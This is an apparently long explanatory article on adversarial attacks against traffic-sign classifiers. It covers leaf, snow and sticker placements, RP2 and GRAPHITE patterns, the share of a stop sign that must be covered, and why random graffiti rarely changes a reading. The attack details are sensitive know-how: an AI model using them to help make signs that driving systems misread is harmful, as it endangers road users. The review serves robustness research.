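Results varied a lot by network. Placements found on ResNet18, the most easily misled of the 11, left the other ten with an average accuracy of 32%. Those found on InceptionV3 left the others averaging 57%. The two VGG networks were the hardest to mislead. Placements found on VGG16 did more harm to InceptionV3, which scored 31%, than to VGG16 itself, which scored 36%.

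The other methods carried over less well. The best set of ordinary stickers found by trial and error lowered average accuracy across all 11 networks to 30%, compared with 54% for the best result from the saliency method, 53% for RP2 and 91% for the best adversarial patch. That makes sense if networks rely on the same parts of a sign but respond differently to a computed pattern. However, all 11 networks were trained on the same German photographs, so they may have more in common with each other than with a carmaker's network.

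In the same table, ResNet18 averaged 8.55% accuracy over the five signs with its own worst placements. If the five count equally, their accuracies add up to about 43%, so ResNet18 read at most about 43% of the stop signs correctly, and only if it misread all the other signs. Although the stop sign was the least affected of the five on average, at least one network misread it more often than not. The 100% from the road might have been lower with a different pair of networks.

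### Leaves, snow and plain rectangles

Several recent studies have searched American signs for positions where an object that could plausibly end up there makes a classifier misread the sign. *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (Etim and Szefer, 2024) used pictures of a maple, an oak and a poplar leaf. A program moved each leaf over a grid of positions on one photograph of each of five signs, trying eight rotations and several sizes at each position. The square around the leaf covered between a tenth and half of the sign's area, so the leaf itself hid somewhat less.

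The classifier was LISA-CNN, the small three-layer design from Eykholt and colleagues. For the merge, pedestrian crossing and turn right signs, the program found a placement of every leaf that caused a misclassification. For the stop sign, it found one only for the maple leaf, which made the network classify the sign as Pedestrian Crossing with 59% confidence. No leaf changed the classification of the yield sign.

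The yield sign was among the weakest in the German road test, possibly because of the list of classes. American warning signs are mostly diamonds, so a network trained on them has few triangles to confuse with a yield sign, whereas the German list has more than a dozen. The American mistakes partly fit this explanation. The network labelled the merge sign as Pedestrian Crossing and the pedestrian crossing sign as Signal Ahead, and all three are warning diamonds. But this can't explain why the network labelled a stop sign with a maple leaf on it as a pedestrian crossing.

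Snow was more harmful than leaves. *Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (Etim, 2025) tested nine pictures of snow, made with image generators, on five photographs of signs from Google Street View. For each picture and sign, a search looked for the position that gave the highest confidence in a wrong answer. All nine pictures caused the stop sign to be misread as Speed Limit 25, Speed Limit 45, Yield or Signal Ahead, with confidence between 33% and 82%. Across the five signs, 43 of the 45 searches found a position that caused a misreading, and both failures were on the yield sign. Because these are worst cases, they don't indicate how often real snowfall would cause a misreading.

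Plain rectangles can also cause misreadings. In *Adversarial Universal Stickers*, Etim and Szefer (2025) looked for a single sticker position that would make a network misread a stop, a yield and a merge sign. They tried every combination of height and width from 5% to 50% of the sign's size, in steps of 5 percentage points. The best black rectangle made the network read all three signs as Pedestrian Crossing, with 87% confidence for the stop sign. The best white one made it read the stop sign as Speed Limit 25, with only 38% confidence, and didn't change how it classified the yield sign. A yield sign is already mostly white, so a white sticker hides less of it.

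That black rectangle measured 40% by 50%. If those are shares of the sign's width and height, it covered about 24% of the octagon in a single block, somewhat more than the 18% covered in the German road test. The same position had to work for three signs, so it wasn't the worst one for the stop sign. The published results by size are averages over the three signs, so they don't show the smallest rectangle that would change the answer for the stop sign.

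These three studies are the strongest evidence that covering some parts of a stop sign can make a classifier misread it. But each tested only one photograph of a stop sign on one old, simple network, and the researchers added the leaves, snow and stickers digitally. The network's confidence in Stop was 85% on the clean Street View photographs, so it had less confidence to lose than many larger networks, which are nearly certain. Khan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Traffic Sign Recognition Under Visual Perturbations*, extended this kind of digital test to shadows and patches of light, which can interfere with a reading without hiding any of the sign.

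In *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026) tested real patches on a printed stop sign, at three sizes and in three positions. A camera on a small research car photographed the sign from 30 to 90 centimetres away, and a YOLOv5 detector analysed the pictures. At 30 centimetres, a large white square lowered the detector's confidence in Stop from 0.78 to about 0.51, and a black one lowered it to about 0.55. At 90 centimetres, the same squares lowered it by less than 0.1. The researchers report that confidence varied with the patch's position, but their table averages the three positions, so it doesn't show whether a square lowered confidence by a similar amount in all of them or mostly in one.

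## Why does a little graffiti usually leave the reading unchanged?

A classifier usually reads a lightly painted stop sign correctly because the correct class starts well ahead of the others and the paint removes only part of that lead. Paint that wasn't designed to fool the classifier also tends to raise the scores of some wrong classes and lower others, without strongly favoring any one of them. Several mechanisms could contribute. There is fairly good evidence that networks add up cues from separate parts of an image, but much less evidence that thin strokes blur away.

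### Several cues for one class

*Accelerating Road Sign Ground Truth Construction with Knowledge Graph and Machine Learning* (2020) lists shape, colour, text and icons as the main features of a road sign. A stop sign has the first three, so a classifier that has learned to use them all can still use shape and colour when paint covers the word.

At least one of these cues, colour, seems to be dispensable on German signs. In *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017) trained one network on the colour pictures in GTSRB and another on greyscale copies. The colour network reached 98.54% accuracy and the greyscale network 98.12%, so colour added almost nothing beyond shapes and symbols.

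However, a sign can have spare cues that a network never learned to use. The same researchers tested both networks on negatives, in which light and dark change places and red turns to cyan. Every edge, letter and outline stays where it was. Accuracy fell to about 12.5% for both networks, while ten people given the same task with colour negatives scored 97.31%. People can identify an octagon whatever its colour. The researchers blame the training pictures, which are so alike within each class that a network can do well without learning which features matter. (The published figures are averages over all 43 classes, so the stop sign may have done better or worse.)

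Graffiti is a much milder test than a photographic negative because it leaves most of the sign unchanged. Even a network that relies on red and white edges in their usual colours will still find plenty of them outside the graffiti. This suggests that having evidence in many places protects a sign from being misread more than having several kinds of evidence does. That is consistent with the road test by Bayzidi and colleagues, where the stop sign's cues were spread across the sign.

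Engineers can also add a second cue. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019) adds a separate colour reader to a GTSRB classifier. The reader labels each pixel of the sign as red, yellow or blue, whichever is closest, then takes a weighted vote. Test accuracy with the reader attached was still 97.51%. Blue paint over a fifth of a stop sign would probably leave red with the most votes.

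### Adding up local evidence

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) helps explain how a network can ignore a hidden region. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The paper's networks, called BagNets, divide a picture into small overlapping patches and score every class separately for each patch. They then average the patch scores to get each class's score for the whole picture. The arrangement of the patches doesn't affect this average, so a BagNet would give five loose wheels a higher bicycle score than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

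This crude method works surprisingly well. With 33-pixel-wide patches from pictures 224 pixels wide, the network's top five answers included the right class for 87.6% of the photographs. With 17-pixel patches they did so for about 80%, which matches AlexNet, the network that started the boom in deep learning for images. If a stop sign filled such a picture, a 33-pixel patch would span about 11 cm of it, less than half the height of a letter, so a BagNet would have to recognise the sign from strokes, corners and red-and-white edges.

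In a BagNet, a sticker can affect only the patches that overlap it. A sticker 30 pixels square covers 1.8% of the picture, but if a patch starts at every pixel, it overlaps about 10% of patches 33 pixels wide and 3% of patches 9 pixels wide. Smaller patches limit the sticker's effect more but make the classifier somewhat less accurate. Because the effect is limited, researchers can count the patches' votes to prove that a sticker of a given size cannot change the answer.

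Ordinary networks don't have this structure, so Brendel and Bethge tested how closely they behave as if they did. If evidence simply adds up, then hiding several separate regions at once should lower the score by the sum of what each region costs on its own:

$$\ell(x) - \ell\Big(x + \sum_i \delta_i\Big) = \sum_i \big(\ell(x) - \ell(x + \delta_i)\big)$$

Here $\ell(x)$ is a class's score for picture $x$, and each $\delta_i$ is a change to one region. The equation is exact for a BagNet when the regions are more than one patch width apart. For other networks, the researchers blanked out a grid of squares covering about a quarter of the picture, first one at a time and then all together, and compared the two sides of the equation. The two sides matched closely for VGG-16 once the squares were more than about 30 pixels apart. They matched less well for deeper and more accurate networks, which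 combine information over longer distances.

When a stop sign fills the picture, 30 pixels span about 10 cm of the sign, so paint on the S and paint on the P should affect a network like VGG-16 almost independently. This reasoning is harder to apply to the many sign classifiers that take 32-pixel pictures, because 30 pixels span almost the whole sign in those pictures.

Brendel and Bethge also used BagNets to find the most important small squares in each picture, then hid 100 of those squares, about 13% of the picture, from other networks. The average probability of the leading class fell to 0.15 for VGG-16 and 0.37 for ResNet-152. BagNets were better at finding the squares that mattered to those networks than several methods that had full access to the networks themselves. This is good evidence that ordinary networks rely on much the same local details as BagNets.

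### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a stop sign has ten regions of equal size and that each adds 0.7 to the margin between Stop and the next-highest-scoring class. The clean sign has a margin of 7. If graffiti only hides three regions, the margin falls by 2.1 to 4.9, so the classifier still labels the sign Stop.

Now suppose that the covering has a pattern that adds evidence for the rival. If it adds *a* per region, then covering *k* regions leaves a margin of

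$$M(k) = 7 - k(0.7 + a)$$

because each region loses its own 0.7 and gains *a* for the other side.

| Evidence for the rival per covered region | Margin with three regions covered | Regions needed to bring the margin to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 2.8 | 5 |
| 2.8 | −3.5 | 2 |

In the table, a designed sticker can succeed with a fifth of the area that plain covering would need. Ordinary graffiti is somewhere between the first row and the others, because paint usually adds some evidence of its own as well as covering the sign. Lettering is a particular risk. Brendel and Bethge found that BagNets recognise book jackets mainly by the text on the cover, and both a BagNet and VGG-16 labelled a picture of a miniskirt with prominent letters in it as a book jacket. A number scrawled on a road sign might similarly add evidence for a speed limit.

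How evenly the evidence is spread matters as much as the total. On the imaginary stop sign, covering any three regions leaves a margin of 4.9. If one region supplied the whole margin of 7, much as the first digit does on a 30 km/h sign, covering that region alone would produce a tie. Covering three regions at random would include it 30% of the time and otherwise leave the margin at 7.

A real network scores many classes, and the one scoring closest to "stop sign" may change as the paint spreads. The effect of painting one region also depends on the other regions, especially in deeper networks. The example shows why small amounts of paint do little, but it can't reliably predict how much paint would cause a misreading.

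### Thin strokes in small pictures

Resizing weakens thin marks, so a line from a marker pen may almost disappear from a 32-pixel picture of a stop sign. Each pixel spans 2.4 cm of the sign, so a black line half a centimetre wide fills only about a fifth of each pixel it crosses. If the program averages the colours within each pixel, those pixels become about a fifth darker. In a 299-pixel picture, the same line is two pixels wide and fully black.

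This assumes that resizing averages nearby pixels. Some methods instead sample the original picture and skip the pixels between samples, which can erase part of a line and keep another part at full strength. The camera also does some averaging when the sign is far away, since each of its pixels collects light from a patch of the sign.

Pooling, a step that shrinks the network's internal maps, is a less convincing explanation. Hosseini and colleagues used a common form called max pooling, which keeps only the largest number in each block of four. Suppose a block contains 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, and the 0.9 comes from the edge of a letter. If paint reduces the 0.4 to zero, the output is still 0.9. But if paint creates a new edge that raises the 0.1 to 1.3, the output becomes 1.3. Max pooling passes on the strongest signal in each block, whether it comes from the sign or the paint, so it removes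 only weak disturbances.

This explanation rests on arithmetic about how images shrink, and it would be easy to test on real signs. An experimenter could draw the same lines on high-resolution photographs, resize them to 32, 64 and 299 pixels, and record the margin of a network trained at each size.

### Training with pieces cut out

Developers can also teach a network to cope with missing parts. *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout* (2017) does this by masking a connected section of the training pictures. *Random Erasing Data Augmentation* (Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, 2017), published in the same month, describes a similar method. Each training picture has a 50% chance of being altered. If it is, the program picks a rectangle covering 2% to 40% of the picture, chooses its proportions and position at random, and fills it with random pixel values. The label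 stays the same.

The worked example suggests why erasing parts of training pictures should help. A network that takes its whole margin from one region will get the answer wrong whenever the erased rectangle covers that region, and training then strengthens its response to other regions. Over many pictures, the network should come to rely on more of the sign. This only works if the other regions contain useful evidence. The network can still learn from the octagon when the rectangle hides the word on a stop sign, but if the rectangle hides the 3 on a 30 km/h sign, nothing is left to distinguish 30 from 80, and the network can only learn to guess. Erasing should therefore help more with stop signs than with speed limit signs, although nobody seems to have compared the two.

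Zhong and colleagues tested their erasing method on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. When a random rectangle covered half of each test picture, the ordinary network got 75.04% wrong and the one trained with erasing got 56.36% wrong. Training with erasing also lowered the error rate on clean pictures from 5.17% to 4.31%. Scattering a similar number of random pixels over the training pictures instead raised that rate to 6.52%, so it seems to matter that the missing part is a single block.

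The improvement is real, but a network that is wrong 56% of the time is still no use to a driver. The test also used the same kind of random filling as the training. The experiments with cars and pasted obstructions had the same weakness. The method can explain tolerance only in networks whose developers used it or something like it.

### Why random changes are weaker than chosen ones

If nine pieces of graffiti each raise or lower a margin by 1 at random, they mostly cancel, and the net change is typically about 3. If someone chooses all nine to lower it, the margin falls by 9. The gap widens with more pieces, because the deliberate change grows in proportion to their number, while the random one grows only with the square root of that number.

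*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) turned this idea into a theorem about pictures. It treats a picture $x$ as a list of $d$ numbers and measures a change $r$ by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The argument is easiest for a linear classifier with two classes and margin $w \cdot x + b$, which a change $r$ alters by $w \cdot r$. The most efficient change of length $\varepsilon$ points directly against $w$ and lowers the margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|$. When $d$ is large, a random change of the same length is almost at right angles to $w$, so it typically alters the margin by only about $\varepsilon\|w\|/\sqrt{d}$ and is as likely to raise it as to lower it. A random change must therefore be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long to lower the margin by the same amount.

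They also studied an intermediate case, which they call semi-random noise. Chance picks a set of $m$ directions, and an adversary then finds the most harmful combination of them. If $r^*$ is the smallest change of any kind that alters the answer, and $r_S^*$ is the smallest one available within those $m$ directions, then

$$\|r_S^*\|_2 \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;\|r^*\|_2$$

A 32-by-32-pixel colour picture has 3,072 numbers, so a change in a random direction must be about 55 times as long as the shortest change that would work to alter the classifier's reading. For a 299-by-299-pixel picture, the factor is about 518. But an adversary who controls 1% of the directions needs a change only 10 times as long as the shortest one, whatever the size of the picture.

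For a neural network, the result requires the boundary between the right class and each nearby wrong class to be almost flat. The researchers define the curvature $\kappa$ of a boundary as one divided by the radius of the largest ball that fits against it at its tightest point. Their condition is roughly

$$\kappa\,\|r^k\|_2 \le 0.2\,\frac{m}{d}$$

where $r^k$ is the shortest change that reaches class $k$. The condition is strictest for a single random direction. In a 32-pixel picture, the ball's radius would have to be at least 15,000 times the distance to the boundary. The researchers couldn't measure the curvature directly, but the two-dimensional slices they drew looked nearly flat. They also tested the formula on three network designs and three sets of pictures. With $m$ between a quarter and a hundredth of $d$, the changes required were on average between 0 and 10% longer than it predicts.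 This is impressive agreement, though the published averages stop well short of a single direction.

Paint on a sign fits the theorem less well. A random direction changes every pixel independently, whereas a painted stroke changes neighbouring pixels together and leaves most of the sign unchanged. Networks respond to the edges and blobs that strokes create, so paint is probably more harmful than random noise of the same length. The factors of 55 and 518 are therefore likely to overstate how safe ordinary graffiti is.

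Paint is also a very large change. Suppose each number in a 32-by-32 color picture runs from 0 to 1, and static covers 4% of the picture, changing each number there by 0.5. The length of this change is $0.5\sqrt{0.04 \times 3072}$, or about 5.5. Dividing by 55 gives 0.1, so by the formula the static would do about as much harm as a perfectly chosen change of length 0.1 spread over the whole picture. Whether that changes the answer depends on the network and the margin.

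One demonstration in the paper comes closer to graffiti. The researchers allowed only combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", shifted and scaled at random, with $d/m$ equal to 228. By adjusting the strength of each copy, they made a network misclassify a photograph as a pineapple with words too faint to see. The formula predicts a change about 15 times as long as the worst one. So shapes that have nothing to do with the wrong class can still cause a misreading if someone can tune them finely. A vandal can't tune spray paint this way, because it hides what is under it and can't be added at a hundredth of its strength.

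### Texture, shape and graffiti

A well-known claim about CNNs is that they recognise objects by texture, such as fur or bark, while people go by shape. It comes from an experiment by Geirhos and colleagues with pictures that combine the two, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Researchers count how often a network names the animal that matches the shape and how often it names the one that matches the texture:

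$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{shape answers}}{\text{shape answers} + \text{texture answers}}$$

Texture repeats across a surface, so a network that relies on it should do well when part of the surface is hidden. Paint on the surface might still mislead such a network. A stop sign also has almost no texture, apart from dirt and the grain of the reflective sheet.

The claim is now disputed. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues object that the "texture" in the mixed pictures also contained colours and pieces of outline, and filled the background as well as the object. People in the original experiment answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) adds that some categories were poorly chosen, since boats and cars both have plain metal surfaces.

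Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time instead. They cut pictures into a grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt shape, smoothed them to reduce texture, or turned them grey. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| | Shuffled 3 by 3 | Shuffled 6 by 6 | Smoothed | Grey |
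|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP ViT, trained on pictures with captions | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic network did worst when the pieces were small, so the researchers concluded that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, meaning the form of an object's parts. The comparison isn't quite even, because by the paper's own measures smoothing left about half of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Texture may therefore matter more than the table implies. The difference between the two versions of ResNet50 is more informative, because only their training differs. Some of that difference may come from training methods like Cutout, which the researchers note resemble the shuffling.

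On a stop sign that fills the picture, each piece of a 6 by 6 grid would be about 13 cm wide, half the height of a letter. A network that relies on local shape should be most sensitive to paint that cuts through letter strokes or adds strong edges, and much less sensitive to fading or a thin film of dirt.

Making networks rely more on shape doesn't reliably make them more robust. In *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024) trained a ResNet-50 with each of 39 kinds of altered picture and tested the resulting networks on 17 sets of changed images. Networks with more shape bias usually did better on sketches and silhouettes but worse on noise and blur. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) likewise found that shape bias doesn't explain how well networks handle corrupted pictures.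 The networks that best resisted computed attacks had a shape bias of about 0.5, an even balance of shape and texture.

The only direct evidence on road signs shows a small benefit from having a network's max pooling draw on a wider area. In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) took a network trained on ImageNet and spaced out the points that its max pooling compares. Accuracy on 953 pictures of Belgian signs rose from 84.7% to 86.4%, a difference of about 16 pictures. The same change lowered accuracy on dog breeds, which differ in their coats, from 71.5% to 58.7%. They didn't test painted or partly hidden signs, where pooling over a wider area could help by including more of the clean surface or hurt by including more of the paint.

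## How can a few designed stickers succeed where random graffiti fails?

A designed sticker's pattern is computed so that every part pushes the classifier towards the same wrong answer. The effects therefore add up instead of partly cancelling out, as they do with ordinary graffiti. The computation also accounts for many viewing distances and angles. Two small networks classified a real stop sign with stickers of this kind as a speed limit sign in most or all of the test photographs. In a later road test with larger networks, similar stickers had no effect on the stop sign's classification, and researchers disagree about how much the computed pattern adds to the effect of placing a sticker well.

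### What RP2 optimises

The usual way to mislead a classifier in 2017 was to change every pixel of a digital picture very slightly. Eykholt and colleagues listed several reasons why this wouldn't work on a real sign. Nobody can repaint the background behind the sign, a camera may not pick up very faint changes, printers get colours slightly wrong, and the view changes as the car moves. Their method, RP2 (Robust Physical Perturbations), builds these limits into the calculation. It looks for the change $\delta$ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

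$$\lambda\,\|M\cdot\delta\|_p \;+\; \text{NPS} \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\Big[J\big(f(x_i + T_i(M\cdot\delta)),\,y^*\big)\Big]$$

In the last term, which matters most, each $x_i$ is a picture of the sign, $f$ is the network, and $y^*$ is the wrong answer that the researchers want. The loss $J$ falls as the network gives that answer a higher probability. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over many pictures, including real photographs from different distances and angles and copies that a program has cropped, brightened or distorted. The function $T_i$ bends the pattern to match the sign's position in each picture.

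The mask $M$ is a grid of ones and zeros that confines the change to the places where stickers will go. The first term keeps the change small, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that term. NPS, the non-printability score, is near zero when every colour in the pattern is close to one a printer can reproduce.

A program repeatedly adjusts the pattern in a direction that should lower the total. This resembles training, except that the network's weights stay fixed and the picture changes.

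Averaging over views matters because a pattern that works in one picture often fails in another. In *GRAPHITE*, Feng, Mangaokar and colleagues (2020) tested an existing digital method that doesn't average over views. It found a successful pattern for all 90 combinations of true sign and intended misreading. But when the researchers simulated changes in viewpoint and light, the patterns worked in only 1.5% of cases on average.

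RP2 chooses the position of the stickers as well. The researchers first ran the calculation over the whole face of the sign, with a penalty that concentrates the change in the few places where the network is easiest to mislead. They then put a mask in the shape of stickers or lettering over those places and ran the calculation again.

### The results on two small networks

The researchers photographed each altered sign from 15 positions. Five were at 5 feet, at angles from 0 to 60 degrees. The rest were farther away, with three at 10 feet, two each at 15 and 20 feet, and one each at 25, 30 and 40 feet. LISA-CNN read the clean signs correctly from every position, and GTSRB-CNN correctly classified 99.4% of the researchers' own 181 stop sign pictures.

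For the road tests, the researchers fixed a phone to a car and filmed the sign from about 250 feet away until they passed it, driving at up to 20 mph. They then classified every tenth frame. The table shows how often each network gave the intended wrong answer.

| Altered sign | Network | Intended answer | 15 fixed views | Moving car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, faint pattern over a full-size print | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
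| Stop, black and white stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stop, stickers forming LOVE and HATE | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 66.67% | not tested |
| Right turn, faint changes to the arrow | LISA-CNN | Stop | 73.33% | not tested |
| Stop, black and white stickers | GTSRB-CNN | Speed Limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

These results don't give a coverage threshold, because the paper doesn't report how much of the sign the stickers covered. Coverage isn't a useful measure for the printed sign with the faint pattern, since the pattern could alter any part of the face without hiding it.

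The researchers altered only the arrow on the right-turn sign, yet LISA-CNN never classified it as Right Turn, and classified it as Stop from 11 of the 15 positions. The sign still had the diamond outline and yellow background of an American warning sign, so the network probably gives little weight to outline or colour. Those cues would therefore do little to protect a real stop sign from being misread. The network's confidence in Stop was low, however, between 0.13 and 0.52.

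GTSRB-CNN was much more confident and also more erratic. From 15 feet straight ahead, it gave Speed Limit 80 a probability of 0.98. From the same distance at an angle of 15 degrees, it gave Stop a probability of 0.90. The margin for Stop rose from −4.6 or lower to +2.7 with the same stickers and a camera movement of only a few feet.

Cropping by hand also helped the stickers work, because it kept the sign in the same position in the image as when the stickers were designed. When the researchers cropped partly at random, the black and white stickers made LISA-CNN give the intended wrong answer 70% of the time instead of 100%, though 90% of its answers were still wrong.

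### A sign near its threshold

The LOVE and HATE stickers are the most useful for studying the threshold because they only just worked. The table shows the network's two highest probabilities from each of the eight nearest positions. The last column shows the margin for Stop, calculated from their ratio.

| Distance and angle | Highest | Second | Margin for Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 feet, 0° | Stop 0.40 | Speed Limit 45 0.27 | 0.39 |
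| 5 feet, 15° | Stop 0.40 | Yield 0.26 | 0.43 |
| 5 feet, 30° | Speed Limit 45 0.25 | Signal Ahead 0.18 | −0.33 or lower |
| 5 feet, 45° | Yield 0.21 | Stop 0.20 | −0.05 |
| 5 feet, 60° | Stop 0.39 | Yield 0.19 | 0.72 |
| 10 feet, 0° | Speed Limit 45 0.48 | Stop 0.23 | −0.74 |
| 10 feet, 15° | Speed Limit 45 0.58 | Stop 0.21 | −1.02 |
| 10 feet, 30° | Stop 0.34 | Speed Limit 45 0.26 | 0.27 |

The network ranked Stop first in four of the 15 views, all within 10 feet. At 15 feet and beyond, it classified every view as Speed Limit 45, with margins for Stop between −0.90 and −2.17. If any wrong label counts as an error, the error rate is 11 out of 15, or 73%.

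The network got four views right by narrow margins. Etim and Szefer reported that another copy of LISA-CNN gave Stop a probability of 85% on a clean photograph, a margin of at least 1.8. The stickers seem to have removed more than half of that lead even where the network still answered correctly. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, Yield beat Stop by only 0.01, so a slightly different photograph could have reversed the answer. With one photograph per position and several near-ties, the 66.67% figure could easily have been a few views higher or lower.

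Oddly, the sign was easier for the network to read close up only some of the time. Steep angles can't fully explain this, because the network also classified it as Stop from 5 feet straight ahead. The researchers suggest that mismatched regions weakened this design, presumably meaning that the lettering didn't line up exactly with the pattern they had calculated. Perspective distorts a sign most at close range, which would make any mismatch worse. Correct classifications this close would be little use to a driver, since a car travelling at 20 mph covers 10 feet in about a third of a second.

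With the plain black and white stickers, the classifier output Speed Limit 45 in all 15 views. Stop came closest at 5 feet and 45 degrees, where it scored 0.31 against 0.37 for Speed Limit 45. An experimenter could find how many stickers either design needs by removing one at a time and recording the margin between the two labels from each viewing position, but nobody seems to have published that measurement.

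### How small can the altered area be?

Eykholt and colleagues wanted stickers that worked reliably and passed for graffiti, and they didn't try to cover as little of the sign as possible. Feng and colleagues did. Their program, GRAPHITE, balances two aims in one formula:

$$\min_{\delta,\,M}\;\; \lambda\,\|M\|_0 \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(t(x + M\cdot\delta)) = y^*\}\big]$$

Here $\|M\|_0$ is the number of altered pixels, and the second term is the share of simulated views $t$ in which the network gives the intended answer. A larger $\lambda$ favours a smaller area.

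The procedure is a bit like laying a thin sheet printed with a speed limit sign over a stop sign and cutting holes in it. The program tests small squares of the sheet for how much each contributes to the wrong answer. It cuts away those that contribute little, exposing the stop sign underneath, and then adjusts the colours of the rest. This version needed only the network's final answer for each trial picture, not its weights or scores. It used about 133,000 trials for each stop sign design.

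The network was again the GTSRB-CNN design. Making it misread a stop sign required changing an average of 116 of the picture's 1,024 pixels, or 11%, across all 42 possible wrong labels. Those designs worked in about 81% of simulated views. The smallest of the paper's nine sample stop sign designs changed 51 pixels and made the network label the sign Turn Left Ahead in 80% of simulated views.

The stickers cover a larger share of the sign than of the picture, because an octagon fills at most 83% of a square picture. They cover at least 14% of the sign in the average design and at least 6% in the smallest. On a 76 cm stop sign, 6% is about the area of one and a half bumper stickers.

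The researchers printed two of the designs and put them on a real stop sign. They photographed each design from 14 positions in three kinds of light, taking five photographs per combination. The first design altered 88 pixels, at least 10% of the sign, and the classifier read the sign as Speed Limit 30 in 201 of 210 photographs. The second altered 105 pixels, at least 12% of the sign, and the classifier read it as Pedestrians in 198 of 210. In frames taken from a moving car, the classifier gave the intended answer in 39 of 40 for the first design and 32 of 39 for the second. A detector did nearly all of the cropping, so careful cropping by hand can't explain these results.

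For this one network, the designed-pattern threshold is no higher than about 10% of the sign, and the simulations suggest about 6%. Both figures are upper limits because the search may not have found the smallest area that works. Feng and colleagues prove that finding that area is NP-complete, which means that no known method can do it efficiently in every case, and their program takes shortcuts that can miss better solutions. They also required the network to give one particular wrong answer, and a pattern that only had to cause any wrong answer might need less area.

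A design also needs less area if it has to work in fewer views. When the program checked each design in one simulated view instead of 100, the average area across all pairs of signs fell from 170 pixels to 113, but the share of views in which the designs worked fell from 78% to 20%. A statement such as "6% is enough" therefore means little without the share of views in which the network misreads the sign.

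The program did much worse on triangular signs. Even when part of a Speed Limit 80 sign covered the whole face of a yield sign, the network classified the sign as Speed Limit 80 in only 7% of simulated views. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the difference in shape, and note that a triangle is too small to fit the whole of the other sign. If shape is the main reason, this network makes some use of outlines, unlike those in the Austrian and German study of pictograms.

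### Pattern or placement?

A computed pattern can fail if it is in the wrong place. Feng and colleagues compared a version of GRAPHITE that had full access to the network with a square patch of computed colours, on 90 pairs of signs. GRAPHITE also computed the shape and position, and it found designs that worked in more than 80% of simulated views for 84 pairs, altering 6.35% of the picture on average. The square covered 6.88% and met the same standard for only four pairs. The researchers tried the square in just five positions, the centre and four corners, so a thorough search would probably have done better.

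A plain black rectangle in the right place can be enough to make a classifier misread a stop sign, at least on LISA-CNN. For each size of rectangle, Etim and Szefer reported the network's confidence in its wrong answers, averaged over their stop, yield and merge signs. Their figures show that a correctly read sign counts as zero in this average, so misreading only two signs would give at most 66.7%. The average was 72.3% for a rectangle measuring 25% of the sign's width and 50% of its height, so the network must have misread all three signs, including the stop sign.

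That rectangle, which has no computed pattern, covers about 15% of an octagon, while the rectangle that gave the highest confidence covers 24%. The chosen-placement threshold for this network on this photograph is therefore at most about 15%.

The black and white stickers in Eykholt and colleagues' original experiment had no fine texture, so much of the design must have been in the position and colour of each one. Plain stickers placed by a search might have worked nearly as well, but the paper reports no control with the same stickers in a single colour or in random positions.

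The missing random control also weakens the comparison between designed stickers and random graffiti. The evidence that random stickers do little comes from the 11 larger networks that Bayzidi and colleagues tested, while the strongest results for designed stickers come from LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN. Random graffiti might cause more errors in those two networks than in the larger ones.

Even so, the best designs for GTSRB-CNN covered less area than the plain rectangle did on LISA-CNN, and they had to work from many viewpoints on a real sign rather than in one digital picture. The pattern probably reduces the area needed to cause a misreading, but we can't tell by how much because the two figures come from different networks.

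### The road test that found no effect

In the road test by Bayzidi and colleagues, the networks classified the stop sign correctly in every frame despite its RP2 stickers. At least three things could explain why this result differs from the earlier ones.

The first is the network. Bayzidi and colleagues point out that earlier tests of RP2 used networks with very few layers. Their own networks have between 16 and 152 layers, compared with LISA-CNN's three layers of filters.

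Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, separated the effect of a network's design from that of its training pictures. They trained the LISA-CNN, GTSRB-CNN and CNN-STN designs on both datasets. CNN-STN includes a part that learns to straighten and centre the sign. For each trained network, they calculated one grey pattern that looks like graffiti or dirt and one that could use vivid colours. They printed the altered stop signs, pinned them to a wall and moved a camera towards them. The table shows how often each network gave the intended wrong answer.

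| Network design | Trained on LISA, grey | Trained on LISA, vivid | Trained on GTSRB, grey | Trained on GTSRB, vivid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN (0.7 million weights) | 100% | 100% | 1.71% | 39.14% |
| GTSRB-CNN (16.6 million weights) | 52.01% | 61.0% | 2.71% | 4.62% |
| CNN-STN (0.9 million weights) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

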